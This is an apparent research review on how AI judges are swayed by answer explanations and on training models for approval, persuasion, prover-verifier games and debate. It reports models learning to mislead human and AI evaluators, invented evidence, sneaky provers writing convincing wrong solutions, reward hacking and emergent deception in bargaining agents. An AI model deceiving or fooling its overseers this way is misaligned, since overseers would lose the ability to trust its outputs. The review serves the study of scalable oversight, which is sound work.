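A developer who relied on these judges would greatly overestimate the accuracy of GPT-5.4 mini. The judges' averages imply an accuracy of about 67% for its bare answers and 78% for the same answers with plain justifications, but its real accuracy was 47%. The overestimate may be larger in ordinary use, where the explanation and answer often form a single piece of text. In a test with six of the judges, merging the two increased the effect of explanations on the ratings of wrong answers from about 0.14 to between 0.20 and 0.23, on a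 scale from 0 to 1.

### Why the content matters

Generic text moved the judges slightly toward rejection, whereas empty explanations had led some people to trust a nutrition app and accept more mathematics exercises. Specific support for the answer therefore seems to matter to AI judges. But the generic text was a weak placebo because it never stated the answer, ended with only "moderate confidence", and was incoherent according to human raters. No control repeated the answer without giving reasons, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of seeing the answer again.

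The judges became much stricter when the reasoning belonged to another question. They rejected more than half of the right answers, even though they had to judge only whether the answer was correct. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, however, mismatched explanations barely changed the judges' confidence, so judges don't always notice or penalize a mismatch.

The amount of rhetoric in an explanation made little difference. Three AI models rated how much persuasive rhetoric each explanation contained, from 1 to 5. The plain justifications averaged 1.52, while the averages for the 41 styles of persuasion ranged from about 1.8 to 3.0. Across those styles, the rhetoric rating had zero correlation with how much less often the judges rejected wrong answers. No style averaged above the middle of the scale, so the result is weak evidence about extreme rhetoric. Still, an evaluator who screened out explanations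 that sounded like advertising would miss most of the problem.

The judges seem to have relied on explanations partly because they couldn't work out the answers themselves. When Cai and colleagues replaced the images with blank ones for 11 judges, a plain justification reduced rejection of wrong answers by 23 points, compared with 17 points for the same judges with the real images. But explanations also affected judgments on 70 easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time on their own. They rejected 84% of the deliberately wrong answers to these questions when given no explanation, and 77% when given a persuasive one.

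### Weaker and stronger judges

The effect varied widely between judges. A plain justification lowered c by an average of 0.63 for the eight judges with downloadable weights, which had 2 to 32 billion parameters, but by only 0.07 for the six proprietary judges. Size also seems to help. In each of the three families of downloadable models, the largest judge lost less of its ability to reject wrong answers than the smallest did. With a plain justification, the rejection rate fell by 40 points for the smallest Qwen model and by 18 points for the largest.

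Two proprietary judges, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. Every kind of supporting explanation raised Pro's criterion (c) by 0.11 or 0.12, and so did generic text, so the content made almost no difference. Luna's criterion was also about the same with supporting explanations as with generic text, but its sensitivity (d') rose by between 0.22 and 0.50 with the explanations. Generic text raised Luna's d' by 0.29, so much of that gain may have come from having any extra text to process.

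Luna was less resistant on a second dataset, which had 120 questions about everyday scenes, each with one right and one wrong answer. Its rejection of wrong answers fell from 75.0% to 70.8% with plain justifications and 69.2% with persuasive ones. Its rejection of right answers also fell, from 14.2% to about 8%. Together, these changes amount to a fall in c of about 0.25. The drop in rejected wrong answers is only five to seven answers and could be chance, but it is a reason not to treat Luna as immune. Pro's results barely changed on this dataset.

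Skill at the task doesn't fully explain which judges resist the explanations. Luna answered only 47% of the main questions correctly on its own, slightly below the average for the 14 judges. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy, 74%, yet its rate of rejecting wrong answers fell by 8 to 10 points. All the main explanations came from a small model, and a judge that resists them might not resist explanations from a model as capable as itself.

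*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) gives some evidence for that last concern. The researchers tested judges on text questions, with and without the answering model's reasoning. Seeing a small model's reasoning led weak judges to accept more wrong answers, while the strongest judges often accepted fewer. Seeing reasoning from the larger DeepSeek-V3.1 made all the judges more likely to accept wrong answers.

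Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can use a model's reasoning as evidence. This can be checked against the table, which gives results for three judges on 500 factual questions. The small model, Qwen3-8B, had answered 23% of these correctly. The acceptance rates, d' and c are calculated from the published error rates.

| Judge | Reasoning shown | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | c |
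|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 84% | 50% | 1.02 | −0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 96% | 86% | 0.65 | −1.39 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | No | 91% | 45% | 1.49 | −0.62 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Yes | 75% | 23% | 1.40 | 0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | 91% | 29% | 1.88 | −0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 56% | 8% | 1.59 | 0.64 |

Seeing the reasoning raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3.1's verdicts from 63% to 76% and of Claude's from 76% to 84%. Accuracy rose because both judges became stricter and 77% of the answers were wrong, not because either judge got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Claude came to reject nearly half of the right answers. The strong judges do avoid the weak judge's mistake, which helps an overseer who mainly fears accepting errors, but the reasoning gave them little usable evidence on these questions.

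On grade-school mathematics, by contrast, showing Qwen3-8B the reasoning raised its accuracy as a judge from 75% to 95%. The gain was misleading because 94% of the answers were right and the model accepted almost all of them, right or wrong. It accepted 26 of the 30 wrong answers, up from 12 without the reasoning.

Strong judges can also overreact to flaws in the text. Tu and colleagues added four true but irrelevant statements, such as one about the length of the Earth's orbit, to the start of the reasoning. The answers stayed the same, and about 45% of them were right, but GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 49% to 18% and DeepSeek-V3.1's fell from 24% to 1%. When the same statements came at the end, GPT-4o's rate fell only to 39%.

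Other biases are also weaker in stronger judges, but they don't disappear. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight judges that chose the better of two answers. Swapping the order of the answers changed 32% of the weakest judge's verdicts and 12% to 15% of the stronger MiniMax models' verdicts. Adding harmless padding to an answer also swayed the stronger judges less.

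### Comparisons with people

Few experiments allow a fair comparison of how gullible AI judges and people are. Palod and colleagues' one-sided explanations lowered people's c by about 0.24, which is between the average falls for the proprietary and downloadable judges in Cai and colleagues' experiment. Both experiments measured c, but one used difficult exam problems and the other used questions about images, and the human estimate is imprecise.

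Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, asked AI judges and 19 undergraduates who had passed a test of mathematics and reading to judge the same 40 answers to competition mathematics problems. The undergraduates' accuracy was 83.6% without the answering model's justification and 80.9% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Seeing the justification raised the average accuracy of three AI judges from 55.0% to 84.8%.

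The selection of problems exaggerates how much explanations helped the AI judges in this experiment. Zhu and colleagues chose the 40 answers so that AI verdicts given without justifications were right on half of them. That kept the starting accuracy near 50%, and almost any change to the procedure would probably have improved it. When the judges could write brief reasoning first, they scored 85.0% without the justification and 90.8% with it. This 5.8-point gain is a more believable estimate of the benefit, though it comes from only 40 answers. On problems like these, where a judge can check each step, a justification may well help more than it misleads.

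In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people and three AI models rated the logic of the same comments on news headlines. Labels describing who had written a comment biased the people more than they biased the models. A judge that resists labels may still be swayed by reasons because, unlike labels, reasons are offered in support of particular claims.

### Attempts to protect judges

The simplest remedy is to change the judge's instructions. Cai and colleagues tested five one-sentence additions on 10 judges that saw persuasive explanations.

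| Instruction | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation shown | 40.2% | 22.5% |
| Explanation, no added instruction | 24.4% | 11.3% |
| Be conservative in accepting answers | 30.4% | 14.3% |
| Work out your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% |
| Summarize the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% |

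The best instruction recovered 6 of the 16 points lost. About three quarters of that gain came from two small Gemma models, and the other eight judges improved by 2 points on average. The instruction seems to have raised c without making the judges more discerning, since d' calculated from the average rates was 0.52 without it and 0.55 with it. The two warnings about explanations had almost no effect.

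The test may have underestimated how much it helps judges to work out the answer first. The judges had to reply with a single letter, and the researchers had set the proprietary models' reasoning to the lowest available level, so most judges had little or no room to solve the problem. In a separate test, six downloadable judges reasoned in writing before giving a verdict. Plain justifications still raised their ratings of wrong answers by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.14 without the written reasoning. Even when they saw no explanation, these judges rated wrong answers higher after reasoning, perhaps because they had convinced themselves that the answer was right. Neither test measured how well a strong model judges answers when it has plenty of time to think.

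A panel of judges protects against error less than one might expect, because its members tend to make the same mistakes. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78% of the time. Under the statistical model in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, a correlation of 0.5 between their verdicts cuts this to 71%. Such correlation also kept the paper's own juries from improving reliability. Persuasive explanations probably create such correlations, since they lowered c for 12 of the 14 judges that Cai and colleagues tested.

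Similar problems affect AI models that judge agents, which carry out multi-step tasks. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that changing an agent's stated reasoning can mislead these judges even when the agent's actions stay the same.

Giving a judge tools to check the work is more promising, but the judge also has to act on what it finds. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge that inspected a database and confirmed that an agent had correctly moved all 200 rows. The judge still failed the agent because it deferred to a false assessment attributed to an expert. Without that assessment, it passed the same work with a score of 0.99.

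## Training models to win approval or persuade

When developers train a model on an overseer's approval, the model learns to write more of whatever won that approval. It may become more persuasive while its accuracy falls, stays the same, or improves. Approval can rise in all three cases, but developers can tell them apart with an answer key or a fact-check.

### More approval without more right answers

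Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback and asked people to judge the models' work before and after training. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In a programming task, it wrote a Python program to solve a problem. Several readers without a time limit had already settled the right answer to each reading question, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, an average of 34 tests per problem.

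For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models in separate runs. They built one from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. They had too few human verdicts to build a reward model for programs, so they rewarded a program for passing its two easiest tests. This imitates a hurried reviewer, since people in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. The two-test score's correlation with people's verdicts (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation among the verdicts themselves (0.63).

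People then judged the models' work on 250 questions from each task. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could see the passage. For the programming task, 10 students who knew Python had 10 minutes per program and could run their own tests. The judges earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether the work came from the model before or after training.

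| Task and source of reward | Change in approval (points) | Verdicts that were mistaken | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Persuasion rose in all three runs, while accuracy barely changed.

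The figures also show which answers gained the extra approval. If accuracy stays the same, accepting more wrong answers raises approval and the rate of mistaken verdicts equally. Accepting more right answers raises approval but lowers the rate of mistaken verdicts by the same amount. As a share of all answers, then:

extra wrong answers accepted = (change in approval + change in mistaken verdicts) / 2

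For programs this is (14.3 + 14.4) / 2, or about 14 points, which accounts for the whole rise in approval. With the Chatbot Arena reward, wrong answers account for 8.4 points of the 9.4-point rise. With the other reading reward, people accepted 10.8 points more wrong answers and 4.8 points fewer right ones, so training had lowered d', a measure of their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their verdicts in that run were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from flipping a coin.

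The evaluators seem to have been as careful with the trained models as with the originals. They spent the full three minutes on the reading questions in both cases, and they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests when checking the trained model's programs. But the trained models' work was harder to check. The trained reading model's invented evidence was more believable, and its arguments no longer contradicted themselves. The trained programming model split its programs into fewer functions and used more complicated logic. In one case, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clear layout exposed the error. The trained model's program passed only 26.8%, yet it passed every test the evaluator wrote.

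Wen and colleagues also trained models on the answer key. Accuracy rose, and wrong answers misled people far less often than they did after training on imitations of human judgment. But approval rose only slightly or fell, partly because nothing in this training rewarded the reading model for explaining its answers well. A developer who compared the models by approval alone could have chosen the less accurate one.

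### What the model and the scorer could know

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a reanalysis by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll first posted in December 2025, argues that the reading result may be due in large part to faults in the training setup. The researchers found from the code that the reward models never received the passage during training and scored each argument using only the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself. The model being trained received only the first 482 tokens of the passage, about a tenth of the average length. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to compare the shortened passages with the full ones, it judged that 86% to 89% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question.

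Running the original code reproduced the original pattern, in which reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. The trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, with some choosing A and others B. A model that usually can't work out the answer loses nothing by giving the same letter each time, as long as it argues well for it.

Chandna and colleagues then made three changes to the run with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and rewrote the prompts. They now required the model to reason before it answered, and they instructed the reward model to distrust quotations that didn't match the passage. The reward rose, and so did accuracy, from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy went from about 52% to 50%.

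To separate the causes, the researchers withheld the passages again but kept the newer model and the new prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full passages were essential to the improvement. But even without them, reward hacking, which the researchers defined in this test as reward rising while accuracy falls, no longer occurred, so either the newer model or the new prompts must have ended it. This definition is narrow because it excludes the original study's main finding, that the model argued more persuasively while its accuracy stayed at chance.

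The reanalysis is also limited because it reran only one of the three training setups and included no new human evaluators. It shows that accuracy can rise under this kind of training, but not whether people would find the improved model's remaining wrong answers easier or harder to catch, so misleading persuasion could also have risen.

The challenge to the programming result is weaker. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and the model was limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun the experiment, and said they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect. The result is also weak because it rests on 10 evaluators and the increase in their error rate was barely significant (P = 0.049, compared with 0.003 for each reading run).

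Wen and colleagues replied in the same post that they had deliberately built the flaws into the reward models to simulate flawed supervision. Real overseers often have no time to check a long document, and many companies can't afford to train on long texts. The researchers also pointed out that they had never instructed the model to deceive or directly rewarded deception, so they stood by calling the result unintended.

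The reply is a fair defense of the limited reward model, since even the human evaluators, who had the whole passage, had only three minutes for a text that takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed. It is less convincing about the model being trained to answer questions, because a developer would normally let such a model read the passages. The paper's list of training inputs omits the passage, but the paper doesn't discuss how training without it would affect the results.

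A simple formula shows why both limits matter. Suppose a model's average score is

score = a·R + P

where R is the share of its answers that are right, P is how persuasive its arguments are, and a is how much extra credit the scorer gives a right answer over an equally persuasive wrong one. A scorer that can't detect correctness has an a of zero, so a higher R brings no reward. If the model can't work out the answers, it can't raise R even when a is large. In the original reading experiment, a was probably close to zero and the model could do little about R, which left P as the main thing training could improve.

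The rerun with full passages relaxed both limits, and accuracy rose. Training on the answer key presumably left the passages short, but accuracy still rose, perhaps because the wording of some questions gives away the answer.

In the remaining case, the model can find the truth but the scorer can't check it. Accuracy then depends on whether true answers are easier to argue for than false ones, as in Spence's condition for an informative signal. Experiments that train models to persuade an audience mostly test this case.

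### Training for political persuasion

The largest of these experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), involved 76,977 adults in the UK. People discussed political issues with language models that were trying to change their minds. The researchers measured persuasion as the resulting shift in agreement on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. Because political opinions can't be scored as right or wrong, they measured the accuracy of the models' factual claims, using an AI fact-checker whose ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

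They tested two ways of making a model more persuasive. The first was fine-tuning it on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. The second was training a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The language model then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This second method optimizes for persuasion without changing the language model itself.

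The table shows the effects on two Llama models, one small and one large.

| Method | Change in persuasion (points) | Change in share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.26 (P = 0.23) | +4.89 |
| Choosing the most persuasive reply | +2.32 | −2.22 |

Selecting replies for persuasion made the models more persuasive and slightly less accurate. Training them to imitate chosen conversations made them more accurate but did not clearly change how persuasive they were. Some of those conversations came from stronger models, which may explain the gain in accuracy. Whether accuracy falls therefore depends on the training method as well as the goal.

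Using a reward model to select replies raised persuasion by only 0.63 points in commercial models such as GPT-4.5. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more uniform replies, so the reward model would have less to choose between. By comparison, OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and the newer version's share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. OpenAI hasn't published enough about the training to show whether one change caused the other, or whether rewards for user approval contributed to either.

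### Whether persuasion depends on false claims

A model could become less accurate because false claims are more persuasive, or because it makes more claims and checks each one less carefully. Hackenburg and colleagues found more support for the second explanation. Prompts that asked for facts and evidence made the models more persuasive than any other strategy did, but less accurate. With such a prompt, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. When the researchers told the large Llama model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

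In the conversations expected to be most persuasive, the models made an average of 22.1 checkable claims, 29.7% of which were inaccurate. Across all conversations, they averaged 5.6 claims, 16.0% of which were inaccurate. The first group therefore contained about three times as many accurate claims per conversation as the overall average, but about seven times as many inaccurate ones.

The number of claims explains less of the effect of training than of the effect of prompts. Selecting persuasive replies added 1.15 claims per conversation and raised persuasion by 2.32 points. Across prompts, each extra claim went with 0.30 points more persuasion, so the added claims would account for only about 0.35 points of that gain. This estimate is rough because claims may affect persuasion differently in different models, but the reward model probably also selected for something other than the number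 of claims.

Later experiments suggest that audiences do little to discourage false claims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with champion debaters and professional canvassers. The models were more persuasive, but they lost their lead over the coached debaters when the researchers limited the models to human writing speed and message length. Those limits cut the models' checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally strongly associated with persuasion. Listeners were barely more likely to think a speaker had lied or made things up when a larger share of the speaker's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

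These experiments didn't train the models, so they don't replicate the 2025 result. They do show a problem with using such listeners' approval as a reward. If listeners respond equally to true and false claims, the reward doesn't favor true ones.

The approval may also be short-lived. When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the models' effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points. A reward given right after a conversation therefore favors whatever is convincing at the time, even if most of the effect soon fades.

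False claims matter more when the conclusion is false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had people talk with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of, with the model arguing either for or against it. Fact-checks classified about 91% of the theories as false. The table shows how many points belief moved, on a 100-point scale, in the direction the model argued.

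| Instruction to the model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lying allowed | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |

When the model could lie, it was about as persuasive arguing for the theories as against them. The accuracy instruction greatly weakened its arguments for the theories but made no significant difference to its arguments against them. Part of the reduction came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory. In the rest, its arguments kept 64% of their original effect. Political opinions showed no such pattern, perhaps because facts often support both sides.

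An accuracy requirement can thus help meet Spence's condition by making false conclusions harder to argue for. Training that penalized false claims might do the same, although Costello and colleagues tested only an instruction. Such training would not stop a model from misleading people with true statements. Models that were allowed to lie still raised belief in the theories by about 11 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. A fact-checker who scores each claim separately can therefore miss a false overall impression.

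The advantage of arguing for the truth may also shrink as models improve. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues found that being right helped AI advisors less than it helped human ones. They suggest that highly persuasive speakers can make a good case for either side and so depend less on being right. If so, approval would become a worse guide to accuracy as models became more persuasive. But the AI and human advisors differed in many other ways, and the experiment didn't compare the same model before and after training.

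### Competing for customers, voters and followers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. The models worked from real product descriptions, candidate biographies and news articles. For each source text, the model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the message most of the audience preferred. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

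The table gives results for the second version. The gain in wins is how far the trained model's win rate against its original version exceeded 50%. GPT-4o judged false content, which means misrepresentation in sales pitches and disinformation in the other two tasks. The last column shows results from repeating the training with a second simulated audience, which El and Zou described by age, sex, income and similar traits instead of biographies.

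| Task and model | Gain in wins (points) | Messages with false content | Relative change | Relative change, second audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 | 0.91% → 1.27% | +40% | +6% |
| Sales, Llama | +5.9 | 2.28% → 2.60% | +14% | +47% |
| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 | 5.70% → 7.23% | +27% | +8% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.9 | 5.08% → 6.41% | +26% | +2% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 | 1.66% → 4.79% | +189% | +77% |
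| Social media, Llama | +2.4 | 7.78% → 5.53% | −29% | −3% |

In the main experiment, most runs made the model more persuasive and less accurate. But Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate, so competing for an audience doesn't always make a model less accurate.

Several of the other changes are small. El and Zou tested each model on 1,024 items, so Llama's 14% rise in misrepresentation is a change from about 23 sales pitches to 27, which could easily be chance. Qwen's rise from about 17 misleading posts to 49 is much less likely to be chance. The published error margins come from grading the same messages three times, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

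The abstract also combines sales and election figures from different runs, though its social media figures come from the same run. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the run that gained 6.3 points increased misrepresentation by only 5.7%. The increases of 22.3% in election disinformation and 12.5% in populist rhetoric come from a run that gained 2.4 points, not the 4.9 in the abstract.

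With the second audience, wins increased more in most runs, but election disinformation didn't change on average and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly. Populist rhetoric rose in every run with both audiences. El and Zou's conclusion that competition consistently erodes good behavior is therefore too strong. Training reliably made the messages more popular, but its effect on their accuracy depended on the model, the task and the audience.

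The simulated audience saw only the messages, not the product descriptions or articles behind them. In one sales pitch, the trained model claimed that a watch case was made of soft, flexible silicone. The model had access to the product description, which didn't mention silicone, but the simulated customers couldn't check it. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalize made-up claims, which might reduce the problem.

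Real people shared the simulated audience's preferences to some extent. Shown pairs of product descriptions, they preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, almost exactly the share the simulation had predicted. This confirms that the gain in persuasion carried over to people, but doesn't show whether they would have noticed or minded the false claims.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) studied models that bargain with each other when each side has only part of the information. It found that training the models only to get the best deal made them more deceptive, even though deception was not rewarded and the training penalized moving too far from the original model. Their language stayed bland while they made offers the other side should have walked away from. An overseer watching for pushy language would have missed the deception, but an ordinary AI judge could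 detect it.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) separates how often a model lies from how often its lies succeed. Fine-tuning on examples graded for successful deception made some lies more successful with no clear change in how often the model lied, so counting lies would have missed the effect. GPT-5.1 graded both the training examples and the final results, so the trained model may have learned what fools that particular judge. A short, 50-step run of reinforcement learning produced no clear change in behavior.

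## Training models against a critic or a checker

In most of these experiments, the scorer stayed the same while the model learned to produce answers it rated highly. Researchers have tried two ways to make the scorer harder to fool. Some retrain it on wrong answers that it wrongly rated highly. Others leave it unchanged and train a second model to point out errors to the scorer.

### Retraining the checker

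In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained two OpenAI models on grade-school mathematics problems. The larger model, the prover, wrote solutions, and the smaller one, the verifier, scored how likely each was to be right. In the main experiment, the verifier's original training had used about a thousandth as much computing as the prover's.

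The prover was instructed to be either helpful or sneaky. In both roles, it earned the most when the verifier gave its solution a high score, provided the solution was right for the helpful role or wrong for the sneaky one. A program checked whether solutions were right by comparing their final answers with an answer key.

Each round of training had three steps:

1. The researchers trained the verifier on a balanced mixture of right and wrong solutions, including some from the provers of earlier rounds.
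2. They kept the verifier fixed and trained the prover in both roles.
3. They added the new solutions to the verifier's training data and started again with fresh copies of both models.

A trick that fooled the verifier in one round thus became an example of a wrong solution in the next.

The goal was a prover and verifier that meet two conditions. Let v(x, z) be the verifier's score, from 0 to 1, for solution z to problem x.

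- **Completeness:** for every problem x, the helpful prover's solution is right and gets a score of 1.
- **Soundness:** if solution z is wrong, v(x, z) = 0, whichever prover of the same kind wrote it.

The verifier must accept all of the helpful prover's answers, which are all correct (H = 100%), and no wrong answers (F = 0%). F must stay at zero even while a prover trains to raise it, which is a much harder test than most AI judges have faced. Kirchner and colleagues prove that, if provers can be any function, the game has an equilibrium exactly when both conditions hold. Real networks meet neither condition perfectly, so the researchers measured how close training came.

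### The cost of legible solutions

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only to get the right answer. Its accuracy rose sharply, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible.

The researchers then asked 75 people to judge solutions within 45 seconds each, collecting 15,983 judgments. People were slower and less accurate with solutions from the prover trained only for right answers than with those from the original model. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the work, reports that they made nearly twice as many errors. Accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't solve reliably, where checking matters most. Some of the drop may come from length alone, since a long solution takes more of the 45 seconds to read even if it is clear.

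Training with the verifier avoided this decline. Over successive rounds, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately, until they judged them as well as they had judged the original model's. People benefited even though the prover had only learned to pass a small model's checks.

But the helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained for correct answers alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the accuracies as 60% and 80%, respectively. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

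Kim and Lee tried to make solutions checkable without losing accuracy by dividing the work between two models. They trained a solver only to get right answers, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier could check them. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time, and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. A single prover trained in much the same way as Kirchner's was right only 22.3% of the time.

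Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. They call a translation faithful if it reaches the solver's final answer, even if it doesn't report how the solver got there. Like the model that wrote one-sided explanations for Palod and colleagues, the translator writes a justification for an answer that another model has already produced. How useful the translator is therefore depends on whether the verifier can detect wrong answers.

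### Training for convincing wrong answers

The sneaky prover's errors became harder to notice. In one of OpenAI's examples, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. After one round of training, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 × 9 = 36. After three rounds, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15, and then correctly calculated that 5 × 15 = 75. A reader can spot the first error from the equation alone but has to check the problem to spot the second.

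People's accuracy rose over the rounds when they judged the helpful prover's solutions and fell when they judged the sneaky prover's. The fall is less certain because it comes from a pilot study in which 10 people saw the rounds in order over a month, so they may have grown tired. In the main study, the researchers assigned solutions at random.

As in Wen and colleagues' experiments, training made answers more convincing without making them right. The two provers were the same network given different instructions, and both became more convincing to the verifier within each round. In the first few rounds, the sneaky prover's wrong solutions eventually scored at least as high as the helpful prover's right ones. Training only for right answers instead produced accurate solutions that people struggled to check.

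In another version of the experiment, the researchers gave the prover no role and rewarded it only for a high score from the verifier. They continued each round until the prover's accuracy fell below 20%, then retrained the verifier on the results. Later verifiers generally took longer to fool, but people didn't become significantly better at judging the solutions. The human data come from the same pilot and are weak evidence, but they suggest that a checker that is harder to fool doesn't necessarily lead to text that people can check.

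The verifier's size also affected its robustness. A verifier with a hundredth of the prover's training compute withstood all three kinds of attack for 8,000 steps once the researchers had retrained it. One with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until round 4. But a verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, perhaps because the sneaky prover could easily predict its mistakes.

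Retraining may also teach the verifier to recognize the sneaky prover's style instead of its errors. Kirchner and colleagues suspect this happened under one alternative reward, where the helpful and sneaky provers kept such different styles that a tiny model could tell them apart throughout training.

This training required known right answers, both to reward the prover and to show the verifier which convincing solutions were wrong. Developers could train on problems with known answers and hope that the clearer style carries over to other problems. Kirchner and colleagues used only one kind of problem, so they couldn't test whether it does.

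### The premise behind debate

Debate is an attempt to train models on questions that have no answer key. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge and rewarding the one the judge picks. Their central claim is that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", but they say that whether this is true is an empirical question and the answer may vary by setting.

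Counting prime numbers illustrates the idea. Suppose a debater says how many primes there are below a million. The judge can't count them, but can ask the debater how many are in each half of the range. The two counts must add up to the total, so if the total is wrong, at least one of them is wrong too. The opponent points to a wrong count, and the debater has to divide that half again. After about 20 divisions, the dispute is about a single number, which the judge can check.

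With perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick checks could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Without an opponent, the same judge could settle only questions in NP, whose answers come with a proof that is quick to check. ("Reasonable" and "quick" here mean that the memory or time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the question.)

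Ordinary arguments don't always divide so neatly. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns that misleading arguments may let a compelling lie beat the correct answer. The opponent is meant to make false claims harder to defend, which would help meet Spence's condition for an informative signal, but this works only if the judge can recognize a good refutation.

### Tests of the premise

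*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence for the premise. Two models that could read a science fiction story argued for different answers to a question about it, in front of a judge who could see only the passages they quoted. In a second condition, a lone advisor argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

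| Judge | Accuracy without help | With a lone advisor | With a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also made the arguments more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 versions and using the one that another model predicted the judge would prefer. This made AI judges more accurate when they saw a debate but less accurate when they heard from an advisor with no opponent.

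But the setup favored the truth. A program marked which quotations really came from the story, and the judges were told to trust only those, so debaters couldn't invent evidence. Debate also gave judges access to a text they couldn't otherwise read. An AI judge that could read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time.

Debate has been less useful when judges have the same information as the debaters. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested AI judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat a lone advisor on every task. But when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

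In the same experiments, the models could also choose which answer to defend, which is closer to ordinary use. A lone advisor convinced judges equally often whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. When the advisor faced an opponent, judges were much better at rejecting wrong choices and only slightly worse at accepting right ones.

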